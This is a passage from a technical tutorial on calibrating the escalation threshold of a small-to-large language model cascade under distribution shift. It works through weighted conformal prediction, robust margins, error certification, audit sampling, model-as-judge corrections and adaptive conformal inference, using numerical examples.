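|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 0.625 | 500 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Hard | 200 | 2.5 | 500 | 12 | 30 |
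| All | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 24 | 37.5 |

The weighted accepted-error rate is 37.5/1,000 = 3.75%, which is exactly the rate on the drifted traffic, and the operator can calculate it without labelling any new messages. To meet the 3% limit for a hard message, (weight of wrong accepted answers + 2.5)/(1,000 + 2.5) must be at most 3%, so the wrong accepted answers can have a total weight of at most about 27.6. Tightening the threshold enough to escalate four of the wrong hard answers would reduce their total weight from 37.5 to 27.5. A routine message has a smaller weight and allows a slightly looser threshold, but an operator who wants a single threshold can use 2.5 for every message.

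Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this by the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here the 1,000 examples have an effective size of 1,000²/(800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640, so coverage varies about 25% more from one calibration set to another than it would with equal weights. The formula is a rule of thumb, but in their experiment, coverage with weights varied about as much as coverage without weights on a calibration set of the effective size.

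As in the unweighted method, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that an operator can get a guarantee for their particular calibration set by running the weighted method at a stricter level. How much stricter depends on the bound used in the proof. In one of the paper's examples, a rare kind of query becomes 21 times as common while the rest of the traffic hardly changes. A bound that depends on the largest weight is then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, although the set keeps most of its effective size by the formula above.

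The paper also considers rejection sampling, which keeps each calibration example with a probability proportional to its weight. In the running example, this keeps all 200 hard messages and a random quarter of the routine ones. This leaves an ordinary calibration set of about 400 messages, half of them hard, and the operator can run fixed-sequence testing on it with the exact binomial bound. The drawback is a smaller sample, 400 messages instead of an effective 640.

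### Estimating the weights

An operator rarely has reliable "hard" and "routine" labels, so the weights have to be estimated from the messages themselves. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell calibration messages from live ones. If it gives a message probability p of being live, the weight is proportional to the odds, p/(1 − p). With 1,000 calibration messages and 10,000 live ones, a classifier that output the true probabilities would give odds of 5,000 to 200 (25) for a hard message and 5,000 to 800 (6.25) for a routine one. Dividing by 10, because there are ten times as many live messages, gives 2.5 and 0.625 again.

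They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by airfoils, with five input variables and a 90% target. They created the shift artificially, so the true weights were known. Average coverage over 5,000 random splits was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The test was favourable because there were only five inputs and one of the two classifiers, logistic regression, had exactly the right form for the shift. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of 1 that a query was live, which would make the weight infinite, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

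Errors in the weights carry over to the threshold. If the classifier's output implied that 40% of messages were hard when the true share was 50%, the weights would be 2 and 0.75. The estimated accepted-error rate would then be 3.3% instead of 3.75%, and the corrected threshold would be too loose.

Estimation is much harder for text, because two sets of prompts can differ in many ways unrelated to difficulty. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) convert each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then train the classifier on those lists. A live prompt unlike anything in the calibration set can also get a very large weight. If that weight exceeds a share α of the total, the prediction set contains every answer and a one-answer rule escalates the prompt. Lin and colleagues replace the live prompt's weight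 with the largest weight in the calibration set, which also gives one threshold for the whole batch of live prompts.

This change replaces the exact guarantee with a total variation bound like that of Barber and colleagues.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 MMLU subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs, with a coverage target of 90%. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell far below the target on some pairs, and several missed it on more than half. Weighting raised median coverage for all 16 models and made severe shortfalls much rarer, with the largest gains where ordinary coverage was worst. It also made the prediction sets modestly larger.

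Some of that improvement may come from caution rather than from accurate weights. The substituted weight makes up between 1/(m + 1) and 1/(√m + 1) of the total weight, where m is the effective sample size. At m = 640, this share is at most 3.8%. If two subjects are so different that m falls to 25, it can reach 16.7%. At a 90% target, that puts every answer in every set, so a cascade would be safe only because it escalates everything.

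### What unlabelled queries cannot reveal

In the running example's second drift, 8% of accepted routine answers are wrong instead of 2%, but the messages and confidence scores are the same as before, so every weight is 1. The weighted count of wrong accepted answers stays at 24 in 1,000, so the correction keeps the old threshold, which now lets through 600 wrong answers a day.

A better estimator would not help. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* for prediction sets that must reach the coverage target separately for each possible correct answer. They construct two situations with the same labelled calibration data and the same live queries, but different correct answers for some of those queries. A method without live labels must produce the same sets in both. If those sets are large enough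 for the harder situation, they are larger than necessary in the easier one, however many unlabelled queries the method sees.

For a cascade, the original traffic and the second drift are such a pair. An operator who wants to be safe in both without checking any answers has to escalate as if the second drift had already happened. Escalating every query is always safe, so labels are needed only to make a valid threshold useful. The result applies when the shift can take any form, so it does not rule out corrections under covariate shift or changed class frequencies, where an assumption links the old labels to the new traffic. But unlabelled queries cannot confirm that assumption either. Angelopoulos and colleagues handle changed class frequencies with the same weighted method, using weights that depend on the correct answer instead of the query.

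In Han and colleagues' experiments, thresholds computed from old labels performed differently from one shift to another. On a shift from clip art to photographs, average coverage was 98.1% against a 90% target, but coverage for the worst of 65 classes was only 19.2%. Computing a separate threshold for each class from the clip-art labels raised the worst class to 86.4% but doubled the size of the prediction sets. On a shift between two collections of recorded human movements, the same method left average coverage near 50% and the worst class near zero. An operator could not have predicted from the old thresholds alone which of these outcomes would occur.

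Their alternative is to label some live queries. For K classes and a tolerance of ε in the thresholds, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to K log K/ε². With 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence in all the thresholds at once, each class needs 74 labels to get a usable threshold, or 4,440 in total. Even with 149 labels per class, the prediction sets were 2.25 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels, which doesn't guarantee all the thresholds jointly. A service with one error limit over all its queries has a much easier task.

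### A margin for the worst nearby distribution

The operator can also choose a threshold that holds for every shift up to a certain size, without estimating the shift. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) defines a ball of distributions around the calibration data and protects against the worst one in it. With the chi-squared divergence, the size ρ of a shift is half the average squared difference between the weights and 1. For the first drift, ρ is ½(0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 1.5²), or about 0.28.

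They prove that the worst case over the ball is simply an ordinary threshold at a stricter level. Applied to the accepted-error rate, the same calculation says that a rate of r on the old traffic can rise to at most

r + √(2ρr(1 − r)).

At ρ = 0.28, the rate of wrong accepted answers could rise from the current 2.4% to 13.9%, although the first drift raises it only to 3.75%. To keep the worst case within 3%, the rate on the old traffic must be at most 0.145%, or about 14 wrong accepted answers a day instead of 240. At that rate, a calibration set of 1,000 could contain no wrong accepted answers.

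The number of extra escalations depends on how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers among those accepted. The cascade would escalate about 225 more messages a day with perfect separation and about 6,200 more with none. With no separation, it would accept 4% of traffic, which is below the break-even rate of 10%.

The margin does protect against the second drift, which weighting misses. If nothing else changes, that drift has a ρ of only about 0.06, well inside the same ball, so the strict threshold would keep the accepted-error rate within 3% under either drift. But the operator has to choose ρ in advance and can't tell from unlabelled traffic how far the correct answers will move.

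Cauchois and colleagues suggest choosing ρ by searching the calibration data for large groups of similar examples with poor coverage, then making the margin wide enough to protect those groups. They tested this on newly collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ordinary conformal prediction covered about 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a 95% target, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a 90% target. Prediction sets with the wider margin had higher coverage on both and were not much larger. The search accounts only for changes in the mix of examples, so these results do not show that it would find the right margin if the correct answers changed.

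Protecting known groups directly can require removing far fewer wrong answers than protecting against every distribution in a ball. In the running example, the accepted-error rate is 1.5% on routine messages and 6% on hard ones. If the operator tightened the threshold until the rate on hard messages was 3%, the cascade would meet the limit for *any* mix of the two. This would mean removing 60 wrong hard answers a day, compared with about 225 wrong answers for the ball, but it would not protect against the second drift.

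### Promising an error limit and a minimum acceptance rate

A cascade can meet any error limit by accepting almost nothing, which defeats its purpose. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) therefore seek to guarantee, under covariate shift, both a selective error of at most α and an acceptance rate of at least β on live traffic. They call the second condition a coverage floor, where "coverage" means the share of queries answered rather than the coverage of prediction sets. Their procedure tests a fixed list of thresholds and either certifies one that meets both conditions with confidence 1 − δ or certifies none.

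The two kinds of data pay for different halves of the promise. Labelled calibration examples establish the error rate, while unlabelled live queries establish the acceptance rate, which needs no correct answers. The amounts depend on the slack s, the gap between β and the highest acceptance rate at which the error limit is achievable. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the procedure needs

β/(κs)² labelled examples and β/s² unlabelled queries,

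where κ is how far the error rate of the least reliable queries accepted at that highest rate exceeds α. Suppose the cascade could accept at most 70% of queries within its error limit. Promising 65% instead of 60% halves the slack and quadruples both requirements. If κ is 0.2, the labelled requirement is 25 times the unlabelled one. For a service with 10,000 unlabelled messages a day, labels are clearly the bottleneck.

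Liu and colleagues use pairs of situations that are hard to tell apart to prove that no valid procedure can do fundamentally better. In one pair, the queries are identical but the error rate on some accepted queries differs slightly, so only labels can distinguish the two situations. In the other pair, the error rate on each query is the same, but live traffic in one situation has moved slightly towards risky queries, so only live queries can distinguish them.

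These amounts are achievable when the weights are known. If the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, of 2 or more, certification can be impossible with any amount of data. Liu and colleagues prove this for α = β = 50%. For every pair of sample sizes, there are shifts on which a valid procedure fails to certify, even when the achievable acceptance rate is 25 points above the promise. The operator therefore has to assume some structure in the weights. The practical version by Liu and colleagues divides queries into K groups fixed in advance and assumes that all queries in a group have the same weight.

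They compared several methods on 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs each and a permitted failure rate of 5%. A certified threshold counts as a violation if it breaks either half of the guarantee.

| Method | Settings with any certification | Violations | Settings with significantly too many violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, known weights | 583 | 0 | 0 |
| Certificate, estimated weights | 8 | 0 | 0 |
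| No minimum acceptance rate | 112 | 107,157 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 60,469 | 40 |
| Plug-in estimates | 1,024 | 190,914 | 662 |
| Worst-case margin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plug-in method makes no allowance for sampling error in its estimates. It certified something in every setting but violated the two-part guarantee in about 18% of runs. Weighted conformal prediction failed in all 40 settings where it certified anything, but it was designed to guarantee only average coverage.

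The difference between 583 and 8 comes from not knowing the weights. In one setting with four groups, the certificate with known weights succeeded in every run with 16,384 examples, while the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576, or about 105 days of the running service's entire traffic. With eight groups, the same million examples were enough in 72% of runs, and with 16 or more they were never enough. The two versions also differ in other details, so estimating the weights accounts for only part of the 64-fold difference.

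The simulations also suggest that a measure similar to effective sample size, but computed only on accepted queries, can be a better guide to the number of labels needed than the overall effective sample size. In one family of 640 simulated cases, its rank correlation with the number of labels needed was 0.94, compared with 0.03 for the overall figure. A second family gave weaker support. In the running example, the 660 accepted calibration answers count as about 450 under the accepted-only measure.

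Liu and colleagues also tested the certificate on real questions, calibrating on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) and using NewsQA (questions about news stories) as live traffic. The certificate had to guarantee at most 10% errors while the model answered at least 60% of questions. For both Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, none of the 1,000 runs certified a threshold. More data would not have helped, because a later check against the correct answers showed that Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions within the error limit, and DeepSeek about 21%. The plug-in method certified a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of runs, but the actual error rate was 27.8%.

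The refusals were correct, but an operator could not have learned from them that the promise was impossible, because the same procedure also refused in at least 575 simulated settings where the version with known weights could certify a threshold. Distinguishing an impossible promise from a shortage of data required labelled NewsQA questions.

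## Collecting labels from a running cascade

When a running cascade escalates a message, it can use the large model's answer as a label in place of the correct answer. It usually gets no label when it accepts the small model's answer, even though the operator has promised to limit errors in accepted answers.

### Which labels a cascade reveals

If nobody checks accepted answers in the running example, the accepted-error rate could be anything from 0% to 66%. If the operator hand-picks 198 of the 6,600 accepted answers to check and finds seven wrong, the day's total errors among accepted answers could still be anywhere from 7 to 6,409. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates ranges of this kind for tail risk, the average of the worst outcomes, and ranks further checks by how much uncertainty each removes relative to its cost. Random selection narrows the range much faster because the checked answers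 then represent the unchecked ones.

Escalated messages are not representative of accepted ones, because the cascade escalates messages when the small model's confidence is low. In the running example, the small model would have been wrong on 1,260 of the 3,400 escalated messages (37%), compared with 3.6% of the accepted ones.

Recalibrating on the escalated messages alone can loosen the threshold when it should not change. These messages all have confidence scores below the current threshold, so the sample contains no wrong accepted answers at that threshold. Conformal risk control with a 3% limit would then lower the threshold until it accepted 101 wrong answers, the most it allows for a sample of 3,400. With the 240 wrong answers that the cascade already accepts, the total would be 341 a day, above the limit of 300. The next recalibration would use only the messages still being escalated,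 and would loosen the threshold again.

Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, study systems that record only the outcomes of the actions they choose. A standard method calibrated on those outcomes can have the right coverage on the recorded data and still fail badly on actions the system rarely takes. In one of their tests, where an action could have as little as a 0.1% chance of being chosen, prediction sets with a 90% target covered only about 42% of the outcomes that the worst-covered action would have had. A cascade with a fixed threshold is a more extreme case, because an accepted answer has no chance of getting a label.

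### The large model as reference

The operator could also send some accepted messages to the large model and count how often the two models disagree. Each comparison costs 10 units. In the earlier calculation, the 226 disagreements were close to the true 240 errors only because the 40 errors that both models make nearly cancel out the 26 that only the large model makes. If either model or the correct answers change, the number of disagreements can be far from the true number of errors.

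| Situation | Wrong accepted answers | Disagreements with the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Original traffic | 240 | 226 |
| An update to the large model adds 200 errors on messages the small model gets right | 240 | 426 |
| The company changes its request types, and neither model follows | 600 | 226 |

In the second row, the apparent selective error rises to 6.5%. An operator who trusted that figure would tighten the threshold and send more messages to the model that has got worse. The third row shows the second drift from earlier, with a large model that also follows the old rules. Neither model's answers have changed, so the disagreements stay the same while the errors more than double.

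The large model's answers are safer as labels for escalated messages, where the small model makes many more errors. If the small model is wrong on 1,260 of the 3,400 escalated messages and the large model is wrong on 170, they disagree on between 1,090 and 1,430, depending on how their errors overlap. The number of disagreements is therefore a rough but usable estimate of the small model's errors.

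### Auditing accepted answers

An audit sample is a set of accepted answers chosen at random, with known probability, for someone to check. In the running example, auditing 3% of accepted answers means checking 198 a day, about seven of which will be wrong. The estimated selective error then has a standard error of √(0.036 × 0.964/198), or about 1.3 percentage points. A week of audits covers 1,386 answers and reduces the standard error to 0.5 points.

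One day is therefore too short to confirm that the service meets its 5% limit on selective error. Even with a true rate of 3.6%, more than 5% of the audited answers would be wrong on almost one day in five. But large changes show up quickly. The second drift would raise the expected number of errors in a day's audit from 7 to 18, although it leaves the escalation rate and confidence scores unchanged.

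The checks have to be accurate because errors are rare. If checkers marked 1% of correct answers as errors, the measured selective error would rise from 3.6% to 4.6%.

The audit probability can vary between answers. Suppose the operator can separate the accepted hard messages from the routine ones and checks 44 of the 600 hard answers and 154 of the 6,000 routine ones. This reduces the standard error for one day from 1.3 to 1.2 points with the same number of checks. But about 12 of the 198 checked answers, or 6%, would now be wrong, because hard messages are overrepresented in the sample.

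Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by weighting each error by 1 divided by its chance of selection. An error on a hard message counts as 600/44, or about 14 errors, and one on a routine message as 6,000/154, or about 39. The estimate is right on average because an answer with a one-in-39 chance of selection counts 39 times when it is selected. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) identifies this as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from the statistics of missing data. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) applies the same weights to thresholds that change after each label.

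The weights work only if every accepted answer has some chance of selection and that chance doesn't depend on anything unrecorded that also affects whether the answer is right. The minimum selection probability also limits the accuracy. In the bound Qiao and colleagues prove for their weighted method, halving this minimum has the same effect as halving the traffic. They found 1% a practical minimum in their tests but don't present it as a general rule.

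### Tighter and looser thresholds

To recalibrate the accepted-error rate, the operator needs a sample of all traffic but only needs to label the messages in it that the cascade accepted. Any stricter threshold would also escalate the messages that the current one escalates, so their accepted-error loss is zero whatever the correct answer is. If the operator samples 3% of all traffic, or 300 messages a day, only about 198 need checking.

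After a week with a constant threshold and stable traffic, this gives 2,100 messages. At the 3% limit, conformal risk control allows at most 62 wrong accepted answers among them, and the current threshold would typically produce about 50. The operator can keep the threshold if the count is 62 or lower, or use the same data to find a stricter one if it is higher.

A looser threshold would accept some messages that the cascade now escalates, so judging it requires labels for those too. In shadow scoring, the operator compares the small model's existing answers to these messages, which users never see, with the correct ones. Checking the remaining 102 sampled messages each day would complete the calibration sample. Treating the large model's answers as correct would avoid these checks but could add its errors to the labels.

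Some services learn whether an answer was right only from what the user does next. To judge a looser threshold, they have to accept some low-confidence answers at random. If the running example accepted 1% of the messages it now escalates, it would return 34 more small-model answers a day, about 13 of them wrong. The service is 60 errors a day below its accepted-error limit, so it would stay within the limit but lose about a fifth of that margin.

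### Late labels

Late labels from human checks can bias an audit if the delay depends on the answer. Suppose checkers settle every correct answer on the same day but need longer for half of the wrong ones. An operator who computed the error rate that evening would get about 1.9% instead of 3.6%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that a monitoring guarantee can survive late labels if the delays are independent of the outcomes. If the delays may depend on the outcomes, the operator can wait until every check in a day's sample is complete, or conservatively count the unfinished ones as errors.

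A team of checkers may also be unable to keep every case open. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) considers a system that can wait for at most K labels at once. When delays are unpredictable but have a known maximum, the policy that minimises the paper's error bound is close to a simple audit. It selects each case with a fixed probability, waits up to the maximum delay for its label, and ignores the others.

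The bound on the gap between the long-run error and its target shrinks roughly as (d/T)^(K/(K+1)), where d is the maximum delay, T is the number of rounds, and K is the number of cases that can be open at once. The exponent is 0.5 when K is 1 and 0.9 when K is 9, which is close to the exponent of 1 for unlimited capacity. The operator can therefore leave many cases unchecked, as long as they are chosen at random.

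How much a label delay matters depends on how fast the traffic changes. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well for one simple kind of time dependence, but less well for two others. In the running example, labels that arrive two days late would still be useful during a gradual change over several months, but could come too late to help with a one-day surge. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) points out that thresholds that change after every label can also overshoot, because the system makes several predictions before the effect of a change is visible.

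### User complaints

Complaints are free for the operator to collect, but the chance that a user complains is unknown and depends on whether the answer was wrong. If users complained about 10% of wrong accepted answers and 0.5% of correct ones, the service would receive about 56 complaints a day, 32 of them about correct answers. The second drift would raise the total to 90, but so would a more prominent complaint button that made every user 60% more likely to complain.

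The operator can still combine complaints with an audit by checking every answer that draws a complaint and a random 3% of the rest. Each answer then has a known probability of being checked (100% or 3%), so inverse-probability weighting works. However, this only reduces the one-day standard error from 1.33 to 1.27 points, because 90% of the wrong answers still draw no complaint. Complaints are more useful for finding particular faults than for estimating the error rate.

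### Judging by another model

A language model can check far more answers than a person can, but its own mistakes bias the result. The Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts for them using the judge's sensitivity (the share of wrong answers it flags) and specificity (the share of correct answers it leaves alone):

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the large model in the running example acts as the judge and flags every accepted answer it disagrees with. It flags 3.42% of them, with a sensitivity of 200/240 = 83.3% and a specificity of 99.6%. The formula corrects the flagged rate to 3.64%, which is the true error rate.

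The judge's sensitivity and specificity both have to be estimated from human checks. A day's audit contains only about seven wrong answers, too few to measure sensitivity well. Small errors in specificity matter even more. If the judge flagged 4% of the correct answers in the sample, the corrected error rate would be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. On one dataset, it estimated specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

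Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two figures separately. It starts with the error rate implied by the judge's labels on all the answers, then adds the average difference between the human and judge labels (human minus judge) on the audited ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reviews both corrections when the answers for human labeling are chosen purely at random. The prediction-powered estimate stays unbiased even with a poor judge, because the audit measures the judge's errors directly.

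A good judge can make the estimate much more precise. In the running example, the large model misjudges only 66 of 6,600 accepted answers, so the standard error for one day falls from 1.3 to 0.7 points. A plain audit would need 3.5 times as many human checks to match that. But judging every accepted answer with the large model would use 66,000 units a day, more than the 44,000 the entire cascade uses. Judging a random fifth of them, including the audited ones, would use 13,200 units and give a standard error of about 0.8 points.

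The gain disappears if the judge often disagrees with people. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared model judges with workers' ratings of AI output. Adding the judges' predictions to a small set of human labels did not consistently reduce the variation of the estimates, and it widened the confidence intervals at every labelling budget tested. Recalibrating the judges removed nearly all of their average bias, but so did using a constant in place of their predictions. A small average bias therefore doesn't show that a judge is informative.

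A correction fitted to old audits can also go out of date. In the second drift, if the large model still applies the old rules, its sensitivity falls from 83% to 33%, but the share of answers it flags stays the same. The old correction would therefore still give an estimated error rate of 3.6% when the true rate is 9.1%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends using a sample of true labels to test whether a judge's calibration still holds on new data, so regular human audits are still needed with a model judge.

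### Online Conformal Prediction with Queries

Some services cannot check an answer after returning it. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, partly motivated by deferral to a stronger model. In each round, its method either outputs a prediction set or queries the correct label, never both, so it gets no feedback on the sets it outputs.

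The method, Online Conformal Prediction with Queries (OCPQ), chooses among a fixed list of thresholds between 0 and 1. At threshold m, the prediction set contains every answer whose probability is within m of the top answer's. A threshold of 0 normally gives just the top answer, and a threshold of 1 gives all the answers. The operator sets the target with a parameter β. The reward for a threshold is 1 − m(1 − β) if its set contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the reward is highest for the smallest threshold whose set contains the correct answer. The reward for a query is 0.

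OCPQ keeps a running total for each threshold and repeats these steps for each input.

1. With probability ε, query the correct label and output no prediction set. Work out the reward R that each threshold would have earned, and add 1 − (1 − R)/ε to its total.
2. Otherwise, draw a threshold at random, with probability proportional to exp(η × its total), and output its prediction set. Then add 1 to every total.

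The learning rate η controls how strongly the method favours thresholds with high totals. In a round without a query, every total grows by 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only queries change them. On average, each total grows by (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (1 − (1 − R)/ε) = R per round. The totals are therefore unbiased estimates of the rewards, using the same inverse-probability weighting as an audit.

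The coverage guarantee follows from comparing the method's total reward with that of the best single threshold. A threshold of 1 always includes the correct answer and earns β every round, so the best threshold earns at least βT over T rounds. If OCPQ earns at most N less than the best threshold, it earns at least βT − N. A round earns a reward only when the set contains the correct answer, and that reward is at most 1, so the set must contain the correct answer in at least βT − N rounds.

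More queries make the estimates more accurate but sacrifice more rounds. Skalse and colleagues balance the two by setting ε to T^(−1/3). For a list of M thresholds, expected coverage is then at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3).

The bound comes from the reward lost relative to the best single threshold. This loss grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), and no method can guarantee slower growth when β is below 1. Coverage alone is easy to improve, since a method that outputs every answer never misses. The formulas give the following for six thresholds.

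| Rounds | Share queried | Expected queries | Largest shortfall below β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 464 | 17.1 points |
| 100,000 | 2.2% | 2,154 | 7.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 10,000 | 3.7 points |

The guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs fixed in advance, including one that drifts, but not if users adapt to the system's behaviour. It is too loose for a 3% error limit on a single day of the running example, and late labels weaken it further. Skalse and colleagues handle a delay of n rounds by running n copies of the method in turn, which multiplies the shortfall by the cube root of n. If labels arrived a day (10,000 rounds) late, the shortfall at a million rounds would grow from 3.7 to 79 points.

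OCPQ performed much better in experiments than its bound guarantees. In one test, a small language model sorted prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The model was trained only on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy was 79% on ordinary test prompts but 59% on adversarial rewrites. On a stream of 6,404 adversarial prompts with β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, OCPQ queried about 5% of the labels and reached 72% coverage, compared with a guaranteed 48%. Its sets contained three of the 14 classes on average. A standard online method that saw every label produced only modestly smaller sets at similar coverage.

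In the 72% figure, every query counts as a miss because OCPQ outputs no set in those rounds. Among the rounds with a prediction set, coverage was about 76%. In a cascade, the user would still get the large model's answer after a query, so the main cost is usually money. On one day of the running example, about 306 of the 464 queries would be for messages that the cascade would otherwise have accepted, adding 3,060 units, or 7%, to the bill.

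OCPQ chooses its queries at random, regardless of the small model's confidence, so a cascade's 3,400 ordinary escalations a day cannot replace these queries. The theory also treats the queried label as correct. If the label comes from the large model, the guarantee covers agreement with that model. For an operator who can check accepted answers afterwards, the audit is a simpler option, and it labels the answers that users receive.

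### Labels seen only when the prediction set is right

Other services learn the correct answer only when their prediction set contains it, which is called semi-bandit feedback. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) gives the example of a search tool that shows a list of documents. The user picks the right one or reports that it isn't there, so the system learns about every miss but not which document it should have included.

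Ignoring the misses creates a feedback loop. The remaining examples make the model look better than it is, so the next sets are smaller and miss more often. Ge and colleagues found that two methods that ignore misses fell short of 90% coverage on all three tasks they tested: image classification, document retrieval and setting auction prices.

Their own method starts with every answer in the set and removes answers only when the evidence supports it. After a miss, it records the correct answer as lying exactly at the current threshold, which is accurate enough to find the right cut-off. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − 2/T, the sets have at least the target coverage in every one of the T rounds. But the threshold can only move towards smaller sets, so the method cannot widen them again if drift makes the model less accurate.

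*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) removes this restriction. Its method draws a threshold at random in each round, favouring those that have done well. When the set contains the correct answer, the method can evaluate every threshold on the list. When the set misses, every stricter threshold would have missed too, so the method can still evaluate those. This bounds the long-run miss rate even if the data change in response to the method's choices.

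In a test on 50,000 images with a changing scoring function, this method's miss rate approached its 15% target, while the earlier method's kept falling instead of settling there. In a second test, the mix of inputs changed a third of the way through the stream. The earlier method became less reliable, while the new one stayed conservative by using larger prediction sets.

A cascade could get semi-bandit feedback by asking users to pick their request type from a short list or choose "none of these". Complaints about single answers are not enough, because the method needs a report of every miss. If users complained about only 10% of wrong answers, the method would record the other 90% as correct.

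## Updating the threshold after each checked answer

An operator with a steady supply of checked answers can adjust the threshold slightly after each one, tightening it after an error and loosening it after a success. The best-known rule of this kind is adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Its long-run error rate approaches the target on any sequence of data, including one that drifts, so it doesn't need exchangeability.

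### Adaptive conformal inference

Split conformal prediction computes every prediction set at the same error level α. ACI keeps α as the target but computes the set in round t at a working level αₜ, which changes from round to round. Write errₜ = 1 if the set missed the correct answer and errₜ = 0 if it contained it. The next working level is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is the step size. A lower level gives larger sets. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the level by 0.019 and a success raises it by 0.001, so it takes 19 successes to cancel one miss.

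The long-run guarantee comes from adding up the updates.

1. When the level is below 0, the set contains every possible answer. It cannot miss, so the level rises. When the level is above 1, the set is empty. It must miss, so the level falls. One round moves the level by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Over T rounds, the level changes by a total of γ × (αT − number of misses).
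3. Rearranging gives: miss rate − α = (first level − final level)/(γT).
4. Because the final level lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the miss rate differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT), where α₁ is the first level.

The proof uses no probability and assumes nothing about the model or the traffic. If the level starts at the target of 0.05 and γ = 0.02, the bound is 48.5/T. The table assumes 198 outcomes a day, the audit rate from earlier.

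| Checked outcomes | Days | Largest gap from 5% | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 | 9.7 points | 5.7% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 2.4 points | 5.2% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.49 points | 5.04% |

The last column follows from step 3 and is much better than the two-sided bound suggests. The level starts at 0.05 and can fall by at most 0.07, so the number of misses can exceed 5% of the rounds by at most 0.07/0.02 = 3.5. The published two-sided bound is looser because it also allows for too few misses, which costs money but doesn't violate the guarantee to users.

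### The step size

A large step γ makes the threshold respond quickly to drift but also makes it unstable. Gibbs and Candès analyse a simplified model in which the miss rate rises linearly with the working level. In this model, each outcome multiplies the expected gap between the miss rate and the target by about 1 − γ. At 198 checks a day, the gap halves in about 34 outcomes (four hours) when γ = 0.02 and about 138 outcomes (17 hours) when γ = 0.005.

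The level also keeps moving when traffic is stable. In the same model, with the level centred on 5%, its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points at γ = 0.02 and 1.1 points at γ = 0.005. At γ = 0.02, three misses in a row take the level from 5% to below zero. Every set then contains every answer until about seven successes bring the level back to zero.

Gibbs and Candès show that the best step size grows with the square root of the speed at which the ideal level moves. An operator doesn't know that speed, so this is only a rough guide. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of γ = 0.005 in their experiments and found that much smaller values had almost the same effect as keeping the level fixed.

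They tested ACI on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a coverage target of 90%. The comparison method also used scores from the most recent 1,250 trading days but kept its level fixed at 0.1. Its coverage over two-year periods moved far from 90% on four of the stocks, and it failed on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage on those four stocks stayed within the range expected from chance, and it performed well on the other eight. Every outcome in this test was free to observe, whereas the operator of a cascade has to pay for most of the labels.

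### What a long-run average permits

The guarantee applies to the average miss rate from the first round onwards, so the rate can be higher over shorter stretches. After a long run of easy queries, the working level may have risen so far that the sets are very small when harder queries arrive. By the same sum, the misses in any stretch of rounds can exceed 5% of its length by up to (1 + 2γ)/γ = 52. One day's 198 outcomes could therefore include about 62 misses, a rate of 31%.

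A rule can meet a long-run target without using the model's confidence. In the running example, the small model would be wrong on 15% of messages if it answered all of them. Suppose the cascade accepts all of the small model's answers one day in five and none on the other four days. Its long-run accepted-error rate is 15%/5 = 3%, exactly the limit. But on each day it accepts them, users receive 1,500 wrong answers, and the average bill is 90,000 units a day instead of 44,000.

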